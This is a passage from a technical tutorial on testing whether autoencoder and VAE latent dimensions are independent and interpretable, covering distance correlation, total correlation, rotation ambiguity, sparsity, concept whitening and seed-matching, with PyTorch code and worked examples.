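        changed[:, k] = z[:, k].mean()
        effects.append(((x - decoder(changed)) ** 2).mean() - error)
    return effects
```

The correlations should be recalculated without the dimensions whose effect is near zero. *Decoder decomposition for the analysis of the latent space of nonlinear autoencoders* (2024) ranks dimensions by the flow structures they produce in the output, which helps to filter out spurious dimensions.

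Some dimensions are active for only part of the data. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, call these mixed, as opposed to active or passive. They show with artificial data that variance can fail to distinguish the three types. They combined a narrow peak at zero with a wide distribution, and as they increased the share of the wide distribution, they adjusted its width to keep the variance constant. The entropy, which measures how unpredictable a value is, rose as that share increased.

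Entropy separates passive dimensions well, but Clapham and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of the mean code cannot reliably distinguish mixed dimensions from active ones. In a VAE, the noise variance that the encoder outputs can distinguish them, because it stays near 0 for an active dimension and near 1 for a passive one, while for a mixed dimension it is near 0 on some inputs and near 1 on others. It is therefore worth plotting a histogram of this variance over the dataset for each dimension. A name for a mixed dimension applies only to the inputs on which that dimension is active.

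### Correlations within subgroups

Zero correlation across a whole dataset is possible even if two dimensions are correlated in every part of it. The law of total covariance, which earlier linked the mean code to the sampled code, also applies to groups $g$ of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_k, z_l) = E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(z_k, z_l \mid g)\bigr] + \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(E[z_k \mid g],\, E[z_l \mid g]\bigr)$$

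The penalty acts on the total covariance, so the two terms on the right can be large as long as they cancel. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have mean codes of (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The group means have a covariance of 0.25. If each dimension has variance 1 overall, the encoder can bring the total covariance to zero by giving the dimensions a correlation of −0.33 within each group. Correlations of 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other can also cancel.

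The remedy is to calculate a separate correlation matrix for each group that matters to the interpretation, such as each hospital or season. *VIVALDy* does this for its two flow regimes. But small groups give noisy results. In a group of 22 patients, for example, two unrelated dimensions typically have a correlation of 0.22 by chance.

### Dependence without correlation

Let $z_1$ have a distribution that is symmetric around zero, and let $z_2 = z_1^2$. Then

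$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2) = E[z_1^3] - E[z_1]\,E[z_1^2] = 0$$

because positive and negative values cancel in both $E[z_1^3]$ and $E[z_1]$. Yet $z_1$ completely determines $z_2$. Someone who changes $z_1$ and holds $z_2$ fixed to see what $z_1$ means will mostly produce codes that never occur in the data, and the decoder's output for such codes may be meaningless.

This also happens in trained networks. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, trained DIP-VAE-I on Shapes3D, a set of pictures of coloured objects in a room. Two of the model's latent dimensions represented the colour of the wall. Their scatter plot was radially symmetric, so their correlation was very low, but they were clearly dependent. Hue is circular, so a ring is a natural way to encode it. When there are only a few dimensions, looking at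 all the scatter plots is the quickest way to find such patterns.

For larger codes, distance correlation gives each pair a number. *Repairing Systematic Outliers by Learning Clean Subspaces in VAEs* (2022) sets out the calculation. For one dimension, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$. Subtracting the averages of row $i$ and column $j$ and adding the overall average gives $A_{ij}$. The same steps for the other dimension give $B_{ij}$. The distance correlation is

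$$\mathrm{dCor} = \left(\frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}\right)^{1/2}$$

In PyTorch:

```python
def distance_correlation(a, b):              # one value per input in each
    def centred(v):
        D = (v[:, None] - v[None, :]).abs()
        return D - D.mean(0, keepdim=True) - D.mean(1, keepdim=True) + D.mean()
    A, B = centred(a), centred(b)
    return ((A * B).sum() / ((A**2).sum() * (B**2).sum()).sqrt()).sqrt()
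```

If $z_1$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and $z_2 = z_1^2$, the Pearson correlation is 0 and the distance correlation is 0.56. For Hyvärinen and Oja's four points, the distance correlation is 0.45. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) gives the underlying definition of distance correlation, which compares the joint distribution of two variables with the product of their separate distributions. The true value is therefore zero only when the variables are independent.

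The estimate from a finite sample is always somewhat above zero. For unrelated normal variables, it averages roughly 0.25 with 44 inputs and 0.06 with 1,000. Shuffling one of the two columns many times and recalculating the estimate each time shows what level to expect by chance.

*Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) shows the difference between linear and nonlinear measures by moving 1,000 artificial points to minimise each measure in turn. Minimising the linear measures removed only linear dependence, whereas minimising distance correlation also reduced nonlinear dependence. Distance correlation can therefore serve as a penalty as well as a check, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes it among its methods for separating task-relevant features from confounding ones.

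Mutual information, an alternative to correlation, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A simple way to estimate it is to sort the values of each dimension into about 20 bins. Locatello and colleagues found that the average mutual information between dimensions increased with the penalty weight in DIP-VAE-I, even though the correlations stayed low. They attribute this to the term that holds every variance at one. That term may also explain the paired hue dimensions.

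### Total correlation

Checking every pair of dimensions for nonlinear dependence can still miss dependence among three or more. In Schmidhuber's example of three units, each pair is independent, so the pairwise distance correlations and mutual informations are all zero, but any two units determine the third.

Total correlation covers all the dimensions at once. Despite its name, it is not a sum of correlations but the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones:

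$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = E\left[\log\frac{p(z)}{\prod_j p_j(z_j)}\right] = \sum_j h(z_j) - h(z)$$

where $h$ is the entropy. It is zero only if all the dimensions are independent. In Schmidhuber's example, each unit has an entropy of one bit and the three together have two bits, so the total correlation is one bit.

If the code has a joint normal distribution, total correlation depends only on the determinant:

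$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det R$$

The determinants of 0.74 and 0.03 given earlier correspond to total correlations of about 0.15 and 1.7. Locatello and colleagues used this formula to compare thousands of models and warn that a high value is strong evidence of dependence, but a low one does not establish independence. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about DIP-VAE, whose penalty guarantees a low score on this measure whether or not the dimensions are independent.

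Without the normal assumption, total correlation is hard to estimate. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish real codes from codes in which each dimension has been shuffled separately. If $D(z)$ is the classifier's probability that a code is real, the average of $\log[D(z)/(1-D(z))]$ over real codes estimates the total correlation. Locatello and colleagues decided against using this method in their comparison because it consistently underestimates total correlation.

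Yeats, Liu and Li (2023), in *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, used a similar classifier to recover a known normal distribution. The classifier worked for up to about eight dimensions but failed beyond that, because a finite sample is too sparse in a larger space. They propose a related measure that avoids modelling the joint distribution by predicting each dimension from all the others.

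A classifier of this kind can also help locate the dependence. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) trains a network to estimate the ratio of the two densities for each input, then linearly regresses that ratio on the variables and their products to indicate which of them contribute most. The paper applies this to data given the code, but the same regression would work for the code itself.

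Penalising total correlation also reduces covariance, but penalising covariance has a weaker effect on total correlation. *Geometric Disentanglement for Generative Latent Shape Models* (Aumentado-Armstrong, Tsogkas and colleagues, 2019) trained VAEs on three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits, with separate groups of latent dimensions for rotation, pose and intrinsic shape. It compared a baseline with models that put a high weight on total correlation between groups, covariance between groups, a Jacobian term, or all three. The Jacobian term measures how much changing one group alters another after decoding and re-encoding.

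Penalising total correlation with a high weight also substantially lowered the covariance and Jacobian measures. The covariance and Jacobian penalties each lowered their own measure but had little effect on total correlation or on each other's measure. Penalising total correlation reduced covariance less than penalising covariance directly, and gave the worst reconstructions. Using all three penalties together gave the lowest values on all three measures. This comparison covers only five models on one dataset, and a weight of 100 may not be equally strong for each penalty. The direction of the result is still plausible, since independence is the stronger condition.

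### Mean and sampled codes in a VAE

In a VAE, the results of these checks can depend on whether they use the sampled code or the mean code. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models with six methods, fitted a normal distribution to each model's codes and calculated its total correlation. Stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the sampled code but raised that of the mean code, which people normally inspect. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the mean code directly.

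Cheng and colleagues trace the gap to the law of total covariance, by which the noise raises only the variances. If $s_k$ is the mean code's share of the sampled code's variance in dimension $k$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{corr}(z_k, z_l) = \sqrt{s_k s_l}\;\mathrm{corr}(\mu_k, \mu_l)$$

In Cheng and colleagues' example, two dimensions of the mean code have variances of 1 and 0.01 and a correlation of 1, so their total correlation is infinite. The noise added to them has variances of 0.01 and 1. The mean code therefore contributes 0.99 of the variance in the first sampled dimension but only 0.01 in the second, and the correlation between the sampled dimensions is only 0.10. They also prove that, for a normally distributed mean code, limits on the size of the noise limit the sampled code's total correlation, however high the mean code's total correlation is.

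The theorem shows that the gap can occur, but not why training produces it. The almost inactive second dimension in the example suggests a likely reason. Bonheme and Grzes (2023) examined the gap in terms of active and passive dimensions in *Be More Active! Understanding the Differences Between Mean and Sampled Representations*, and Clapham and colleagues cite their finding that passive dimensions correlate with others. Noise masks these correlations in the sampled code, so a penalty on that code does little to remove them.

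For someone who wants to interpret the latent code, the problem is therefore less serious than the total correlation suggests. The relevant matrix is that of the mean code, restricted to dimensions that affect the output. If the correlations disappear when the inactive dimensions are left out, they do not interfere with interpretation. Discarding those dimensions may still lose a little information. Clapham and colleagues found that adding passive dimensions slightly improved classification after rescaling the code.

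If active dimensions remain correlated, the penalty should apply to the mean code. Alternatively, Cheng and colleagues add a penalty on the noise variance to a total-correlation penalty. They kept the summed noise variance at roughly 0.01 to 0.04, which made the mean and sampled codes almost the same and nearly eliminated the gap in total correlation between them on drawings of simple shapes. With so little noise, though, the model is close to an ordinary autoencoder.

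## Why uncorrelated dimensions can still mix factors

The dimensions of a code can be uncorrelated on held-out data and still be hard to interpret, because each one may respond to several factors of variation. The penalty has the same value for many different sets of axes, most of which do not match the factors.

### Rotating a whitened code

A code is whitened if its dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance one, so that its covariance matrix is the identity $I$. A rotation replaces the dimensions by mixtures of them that keep all distances, as when turning the axes of a graph. It multiplies each code by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$, and the covariance matrix becomes

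$$\mathrm{Cov}(Qz) = Q\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)\,Q^\top = QQ^\top = I$$

The rotated code is also whitened, so the penalty is zero before and after the rotation. The reconstruction error need not change either, because the decoder can undo the rotation by first multiplying its input by $Q^\top$. In most networks, the rotation and its inverse change only the weights of the encoder's last layer and the decoder's first, so the two versions have the same loss even though their dimensions mean different things.

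Suppose the size $s_1$ and the position $s_2$ of an object are independent and both have variance one. An encoder could output the mixtures

$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Var}(s_1) - \mathrm{Var}(s_2)) = 0$, yet $z_1$ has a correlation of 0.71 with both size and position. Raising $z_1$ by one unit while holding $z_2$ fixed raises both factors by 0.71, so the object grows and moves at the same time.

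The number of such alternatives grows quickly with the size of the code. A linear mixture of $d$ factors into $d$ dimensions has $d^2$ coefficients. Requiring unit variances removes $d$ degrees of freedom, and requiring zero correlations removes another $d(d-1)/2$. That leaves $d(d-1)/2$ rotation angles, or 6 for the lung study's four dimensions and 496 for a code with 32 dimensions.

### When the variances differ

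The penalty seems to prevent this mixing when the factors have unequal variances. If size has variance 4 and position has variance 1, the two mixtures above each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. Their correlation is therefore 0.6, which the penalty would reduce.

But the encoder can halve the size before mixing it with the position, and the decoder can double it again. The mixtures $(s_1/2 \pm s_2)/\sqrt 2$ are then uncorrelated. A correlation penalty allows this rescaling because it leaves the variances free. Fixing every variance at one, as DIP-VAE-I tries to do, requires the rescaling. Unequal variances therefore help prevent mixing only if something ties the scale of the code to the scale of the data.

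*PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a linear autoencoder, which has no nonlinear layers, reconstruction error alone allows any invertible mixture of the leading principal components. Adding the same squared penalty to all the weights leaves only rotations and reflections, because rescaling would increase that penalty. A correlation penalty would then single out the principal components, provided their variances differ, because any other rotation would make the latent dimensions correlated. In a deep network, the weight penalty restricts rescaling much less, since other layers can compensate for a change of scale.

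### Two ways to describe El Niño

El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that can peak in the east or near the centre. *LatENSO v1.0* describes it with the two leading principal components of sea surface temperature anomalies, scaled to variance one. The first, PC1, follows the overall strength of the warming, and the second, PC2, follows the temperature of the central Pacific minus that of the eastern Pacific.

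In 2011, Takahashi and colleagues introduced two indices that turn these components by 45 degrees:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{PC1} - \mathrm{PC2}}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad C = \frac{\mathrm{PC1} + \mathrm{PC2}}{\sqrt 2}$$

These are the same mixtures as in the size and position example. $E$ and $C$ are uncorrelated, as are PC1 and PC2, but only $E$ and $C$ give each type of El Niño its own axis. An eastern event with $E = 2$ and $C = 0$ has PC1 = 1.41 and PC2 = −1.41. A central event with $E = 0$ and $C = 2$ has 1.41 on both components. PC1 is the same for both events, and PC2 alone cannot distinguish eastern warming from central cooling.

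The original components still measure something useful, namely how strong an event is and where it is centred, whereas $E$ and $C$ measure the two types separately. The better pair depends on what the reader wants to know, so it can't be determined from correlations.

Some dimensions in *LatENSO v1.0* fit the description in terms of PC1 and PC2, and others fit the one in terms of $E$ and $C$. The correlations of dimension 14 with $E$ and $C$, given earlier, imply correlations of −0.86 with PC1 and −0.02 with PC2, so this dimension measures overall strength. Dimension 22 follows $E$, and dimension 1 has a correlation of 0.57 with $C$ but only −0.09 with $E$. *LatENSO v1.0* identified these roles after training and warns that "a retrained autoencoder would have a different basis".

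### Independence does not settle the axes either

Requiring full independence would rule out some of these mixtures. If size and position are uniformly distributed, their values fill a square, and the 45-degree mixtures fill a diamond. When $z_1$ is at its maximum, $z_2$ must be zero, so the mixtures are dependent. Independent component analysis uses such dependence to recover factors from linear mixtures, as long as at most one factor is normally distributed. But deep networks can also apply nonlinear functions, which can mix factors and still produce fully independent dimensions.

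Locatello and colleagues proved this in their 2019 study. Let $z$ have $d > 1$ independent dimensions, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the possible values of $z$ onto themselves, for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

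The new dimensions are as independent as the old ones, but every one of them changes when any of the old ones does.

For two uniform factors between 0 and 1, one such function converts each factor to a standard normal variable, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts back. Independent standard normal variables stay independent when rotated, so the two outputs are again independent and uniform. If the first factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second stays at 0.5, both outputs rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

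Suppose a method finds the factors $z$ perfectly from the data alone. A second process with the factors $f(z)$ could have produced the same data, and the method would return the same code. That code completely mixes the factors of the second process, so no method can recover the factors of both processes from the data alone. The argument applies to penalties on total correlation and higher moments as well as on correlation.

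A network may still recover the original factors in practice, because the theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, while real data may have structure that a suitable network can exploit. For example, the network might learn the original factors more easily than the convoluted functions $f$. Labels also provide information that the input distribution lacks. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. Their proof covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

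### An autoencoder that mixed known coefficients

Oriou and colleagues generated the artificial data mentioned earlier from four known coefficients. Each input was one of 20,000 curves, sampled at 100 points. To make each curve, they multiplied four fixed polynomials by separate coefficients, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and added the results to a fifth fixed polynomial. They used the correlation penalty partly to provide "a more interpretable set of features".

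The four dimensions that the autoencoder kept were uncorrelated, but they were combinations of the coefficients, which made them difficult to link to individual coefficients.

The last dimension had almost no correlation with any coefficient, yet the reconstruction was far worse without it. If it were a linear mixture of the four independent coefficients, its squared correlations with them would add up to one. Its relation to the coefficients must therefore be mostly nonlinear, so the network did more than rotate them. The loss also rewards good reconstruction without the last dimension, which may have led the network to encode information about all four coefficients in the first three dimensions and the remainder in the fourth.

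The curves are linear mixtures of independent, uniformly distributed coefficients, so linear independent component analysis could in principle have recovered the coefficients from the data. But nothing in the loss made the network use that information to choose its axes. The result shows that uncorrelated dimensions can mix factors even when the factors are independent. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Oriou and colleagues show the correlations for only one dataset.

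### Ordering the dimensions by importance

One way to choose the axes is to require the first dimension to explain as much of the data as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Ladjal, Newson and Pham (2019) took this approach in *A PCA-like Autoencoder*, and *PCAAE* (2020) describes the training procedure. The procedure trains an autoencoder with a single latent dimension, freezes that dimension, adds a second one, and repeats. A covariance penalty discourages each new dimension from repeating the earlier ones.

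In the example where size has variance 4 and position has variance 1, a first dimension containing only size leaves a squared error of 1. The rescaled mixture of the two leaves 2.5 with a linear decoder, so size comes first. If the variances are equal, size and the mixture leave the same error, so either could come first.

Zhan and colleagues argue that when this procedure is used with nonlinear networks, information leaks from early dimensions into later ones, and that the best one-dimensional curve through the data may not exist or may not be unique. A single dimension could also follow a winding curve through all combinations of size and position, roughly reconstructing both without representing either separately.

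They propose training all the dimensions together with a penalty on a weighted sum of their variances:

$$\sum_i \gamma_i\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i), \qquad 0 < \gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \cdots < 2$$

A second term ties the scale of the code to that of the data by keeping the distance between two codes equal to the distance between their inputs, measured along the surface on which the data lie. If the factors have variances of 4 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, the weighted sum of the variances is 3.5 when the axes match the factors and 5 when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. If the variances are equal, the sum is again the same for every rotation.

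A dimension's share of the variance also doesn't show how meaningful it is. For El Niño, ordering by variance selects PC1 and PC2, not the pair that separates the two types. In *LatENSO v1.0*, dimension 22 follows the eastern type most closely but accounts for only 0.9% of the code's variance, ranking 30th out of 32.

### Sparsity

Sparsity can fix the axes when each factor affects only a few measurements. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain this with the linear factor model

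$$x = Bz + \varepsilon$$

where $B$ contains the effect of each factor on each measurement and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the factors are independent standard normal variables, replacing $B$ by $BP$ and $z$ by $P^\top z$ gives the same distribution of data for any rotation $P$.

Suppose two factors each affect a different measurement with strength 1. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns these two effects into four effects of size 0.71. The sum of the squared effects stays at 2, but the sum of the absolute effects rises from 2 to 2.83. A penalty on absolute values is therefore lower for the original axes, whereas the usual squared penalty on weights is the same before and after the rotation.

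A related assumption is that every factor has at least two anchor features, which are measurements that depend on that factor alone. Moran and Aragam note that, under some further conditions, anchor features can be found from the covariances of the data, so they need not be specified in advance. One could also require the first measurement to depend only on the first factor, the second only on the first two, and so on. This removes the ambiguity too, but it gives special status to measurements that may have been listed first by chance.

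Varimax is a common way to rotate principal components so that their effects are concentrated in a few large values. Moran and Aragam cite a 2023 proof that principal components followed by Varimax recover the factors if the factors have a particular heavy-tailed distribution. This gives some theoretical support to the long-standing use of Varimax, but the proof is for linear models. In a deep decoder, no single matrix contains the effects of the latent dimensions, so a sparsity penalty has to act on the decoder's derivatives or on the code. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study language models, penalise the code.

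### Labelled concepts

People can also choose the axes themselves by providing examples. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, whiten a layer of an image classifier and then use the remaining freedom to rotate it. If $m_j$ is the average whitened code for example pictures of concept $j$, such as "airplane", they look for perpendicular axes $q_j$ of length one that maximise

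$$\sum_j q_j^\top m_j$$

The pictures of each concept then have high values on that concept's axis. These pictures can come from a separate dataset and need not match the classes the network learns to recognise. Chen and colleagues updated the rotation during training. They found that adding their module to existing networks took at most one more pass through the data and kept accuracy about the same.

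For a code that is already trained and whitened, a singular value decomposition gives the best axes directly:

```python
def concept_axes(z, examples):               # whitened codes; one index list per concept
    M = torch.stack([z[i].mean(dim=0) for i in examples], dim=1)
    U, _, Vt = torch.linalg.svd(M, full_matrices=False)
    return U @ Vt                            # column j is the axis for concept j
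```

The values on the new axes are `z @ concept_axes(z, examples)`. This needs at least as many latent dimensions as concepts, and any leftover directions stay unnamed.

A labelled axis can still respond to something simpler than its label. In the early layers of their networks, Chen and colleagues found that the airplane axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, and the bed axis to warm colours. It therefore helps to check the inputs with the highest values on each axis before relying on its label. Requiring axes to be perpendicular also works poorly for concepts that tend to occur together.

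### The noise in a variational autoencoder

A VAE can choose its axes without labels because it adds separate noise to each dimension. Galperin and Köthe (2026) recount in *From Core to Detail* that Rolinek and colleagues (2019) linked the success of β-VAEs to decoders in which different dimensions move the output in perpendicular directions.

Let the vector $J_i$ be the change in the decoder's output per unit change in dimension $i$. Noise with a small variance $\sigma_i^2$ in that dimension adds about $\sigma_i^2\lVert J_i\rVert^2$ to the squared error. The KL divergence in the loss, in turn, makes small noise costly through the term $-\tfrac12\log\sigma_i^2$. If $a$ is the weight of the squared error, the part of the loss that depends on the noise is approximately

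$$\sum_i \left(a\,\sigma_i^2\lVert J_i\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\log\sigma_i^2\right)$$

The best noise variance is $\sigma_i^2 = 1/(2a\lVert J_i\rVert^2)$, so dimensions with a large effect receive little noise. Substituting this value leaves $\sum_i \log\lVert J_i\rVert$ plus a constant.

Rotating the code changes the lengths of the vectors $J_i$ but not the volume of the box they span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of their lengths is at least that volume, with equality only if the vectors are perpendicular. The loss is therefore lowest when the dimensions move the output in perpendicular directions.

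Suppose one factor moves the output by 2 units and another moves it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. If the latent axes are turned by 45 degrees, each axis moves the output by about 1.58 units. The product of the two distances rises from 2 to 2.5, which increases the loss by $\log(2.5/2) = 0.22$. If both factors move the output by the same amount, the rotation changes neither the product nor the loss.

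This only works if the network can set the noise separately for each dimension. If the noise variance is fixed and the same everywhere, the added error is $\sigma^2\sum_i\lVert J_i\rVert^2$, which no rotation can change. An ordinary autoencoder with a correlation penalty has no such noise. When a VAE with a decorrelation penalty produces readable dimensions, as DIP-VAE sometimes does, the noise may therefore be part of the reason.

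Galperin and Köthe apply the same preference directly. They train a normalising flow, an invertible network with as many latent dimensions as the data, and add the penalty

$$\sum_i \log\lVert J_i\rVert - \log\lvert J\rvert$$

where $\lvert J\rvert$ is the volume of the box. The penalty is zero only when all the directions are perpendicular.

Assumptions can also be built into the architecture. In *Orthogonality-Enforced Latent Space in Autoencoders*, Cha and Thiyagalingam (2023) use a special encoding of the latent space and train with reconstruction error alone. They report better disentanglement than other methods, especially when the variances of the features differ.

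### Non-negative units

A model is identifiable if the distribution of its data determines its parameters, except perhaps for harmless changes such as reordering the dimensions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves identifiability results for networks that learn to classify, assuming that the log-odds of the classes are linear in the factors. If the layer has enough units, the part of it that affects the classification must then be a linear function of the factors, but it can still mix them.

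They then add three conditions: as many units as factors, no negative activations, and a preference for small activations at a fixed variance. For factors that follow exponential distributions within each class, each unit represents exactly one factor in the best solution.

For example, suppose two independent factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each have an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that represents one of them has a mean square of 2. The mixture $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its mean square is 3. The mixture $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ has a mean of 0, but it is not allowed because it is negative half the time.

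In simulations with ten random seeds, all the networks recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. They recovered each factor separately only when the factors were sparse and non-negative and the activations could not be negative, and even then training was slow. These results support the theory, but the conditions are strict. The number of factors is rarely known in advance, and the proof is for classifiers, not for autoencoders with a correlation penalty.

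### Retraining and matching the dimensions

The simplest practical test is to train the same model again with a different random seed and see whether the same dimensions return. Both models encode the same held-out inputs, and an assignment algorithm pairs their dimensions so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible:

```python
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

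def match(za, zb):                           # codes of the same inputs from two runs
    d = za.shape[1]
    R = torch.corrcoef(torch.cat([za, zb], dim=1).T)[:d, d:]
    R = R.abs().detach().numpy()
    rows, columns = linear_sum_assignment(-R)
    return columns, R[rows, columns]

def explained(za, zb):                       # share of zb that za predicts linearly
    a, b = za - za.mean(dim=0), zb - zb.mean(dim=0)
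    error = b - a @ torch.linalg.lstsq(a, b).solution
    return 1 - (error ** 2).sum(dim=0) / (b ** 2).sum(dim=0)
```

Absolute values are appropriate because a dimension can change sign between runs without changing its meaning. The average of the matched correlations is called the mean correlation coefficient, which Zhou and Klindt use to compare learned units with known factors. Inactive dimensions should be left out first. Five seeds give ten pairs of models to compare.

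The second function distinguishes rotation from other differences between runs. If the matched correlations are low but each run explains nearly all the variance of the other, the runs contain the same information on different axes. If the explained variance is also low, the runs either captured different information or represented it in nonlinearly related ways.

Small codes can have a high matched correlation by chance. If one whitened two-dimensional code is a random rotation of another, their matched correlation averages 0.90 and is never below 0.71. For larger codes, one can estimate the chance level by multiplying a whitened code by many random rotations, such as `torch.linalg.qr(torch.randn(d, d))[0]`, and matching each result with the original.

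Galperin and Köthe ran a test of this kind on small photographs of celebrities. For each pair of seeds, they compared the directions in which the latent dimensions moved the decoded image. They counted a dimension as stable if the squared cosine between its direction and that of its match averaged at least 0.5. The table gives the average number of stable dimensions per pair.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Stable dimensions |
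|---|---|---|
| Flow with the penalty on non-perpendicular directions | 2,352 | 121 |
| Flow without the penalty | 2,352 | 0 |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 15.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 10.3 |
| β-VAE | 32 | 9.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 2,352 | 653 |

The clearest comparison is between the two flows, which differ only in the penalty. The counts are less useful for comparing flows with VAEs, because the VAEs had far fewer dimensions. FactorVAE used only about 20 of its 32 dimensions, so most of the ones it used were stable.

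The network must also be flexible enough to reach the preferred axes. The flows have trainable matrices between layers that mix all the dimensions. When Galperin and Köthe fixed all these matrices, the number of stable dimensions in shorter training runs fell from 47 to 3. An autoencoder whose encoder ends in a fully connected linear layer should not have this problem, because it can rotate its code freely.

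Stability does not prove that the dimensions match the factors, because a method can find the same mixtures every time. Principal component analysis had the most stable dimensions because its definition fixes the axes, whether or not they are meaningful. The flow with the penalty scored below the best VAE on three of four measures of agreement with known factors, across two sets of artificial images.

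Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the dimensions change with the random seed, a name given to one of them applies only to the training run it came from. The code as a whole may still be useful, because rotating a whitened code doesn't change the distances between encoded inputs or the predictions of an ordinary linear regression that uses all the dimensions.

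## When the real factors are correlated

In the rotation examples of the previous section, the factors were independent, so the code that matched them was one of the many with zero penalty. When the factors are correlated, the code that matches them is penalised. Height and weight are correlated, for example, so the penalty pushes the network away from a code with one dimension for each.

Let height $s_1$ and weight $s_2$ each have variance one, with a correlation of 0.6. If we picture the factors as arrows, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, so they are 53 degrees apart. Uncorrelated dimensions are 90 degrees apart, so at least one of them must point in a different direction from its factor.

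The symmetric solution turns both arrows outwards by 18 degrees:

$$z_1 = 1.19\,s_1 - 0.40\,s_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.40\,s_1 + 1.19\,s_2$$

Each dimension then has a correlation of 0.95 with its own factor and 0.32 with the other. No other linear code with uncorrelated dimensions has a higher average correlation with its own factors. The sequential solution keeps height exactly and turns only the second arrow, by 37 degrees:

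$$z_1 = s_1, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_2 - 0.6\,s_1}{0.8}$$

Now $z_2$ measures how heavy people are for their height. It has a correlation of 0.8 with weight and none with height.

A correlation of 0.95 sounds close enough, but the mixing is easy to see in the decoder's output. In the symmetric code, raising $z_1$ by one unit while holding $z_2$ fixed raises height by 0.95 and weight by 0.32. In the sequential code, it raises height by 1 and weight by 0.6. The compromise gets worse as the factors become more correlated:

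| Correlation between factors | Symmetric code: own factor | Symmetric code: other factor | Sequential code: second dimension with its own factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The penalty doesn't favour either of these codes. It is also zero for the sum and difference of height and weight, which measure overall size and build. When height and weight have a correlation of 0.6, their sum has a correlation of 0.89 with each of them.

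Correlated factors also make it less obvious what counts as a disentangled code. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) note that a dimension that perfectly encodes a banana's shape also gives information about its colour, because most bananas are yellow. They therefore require only that a dimension give no further information about the other factors once its own factor is known. A dimension that exactly encodes height meets this requirement, even though height has a correlation of 0.6 with weight. The first dimension of the symmetric code does not, because it still falls as weight rises among people of the same height.

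### What trained networks do

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, carried out the first large study of this problem. They selected training images from standard datasets so that two factors, $c_1$ and $c_2$, were correlated and the others independent. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of each combination was proportional to

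$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They set $\sigma$ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7, which gives correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16 between continuous factors. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models with ten latent dimensions. These covered six kinds of VAE, including both versions of DIP-VAE, with six settings of each and five random seeds per setting.

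To measure how entangled two factors were, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how much the trees relied on each dimension. They then removed any link between a factor and a dimension if its strength was below a threshold. The entanglement score is the highest threshold at which the remaining links still connect the two factors through shared dimensions.

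| Dataset | Correlated pair | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.4$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites (2D Shapes) | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | Two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

On Shapes3D, the typical score for the other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09, so the entanglement was specific to the correlated pair. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets, where the models separated the factors less well to begin with. The effect was in the same direction for all six methods.

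When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, two dimensions typically each encoded both factors. One followed the main trend, in which size and angle rise together, and the other followed departures from that trend. This is the same sum-and-difference code as in the height and weight example.

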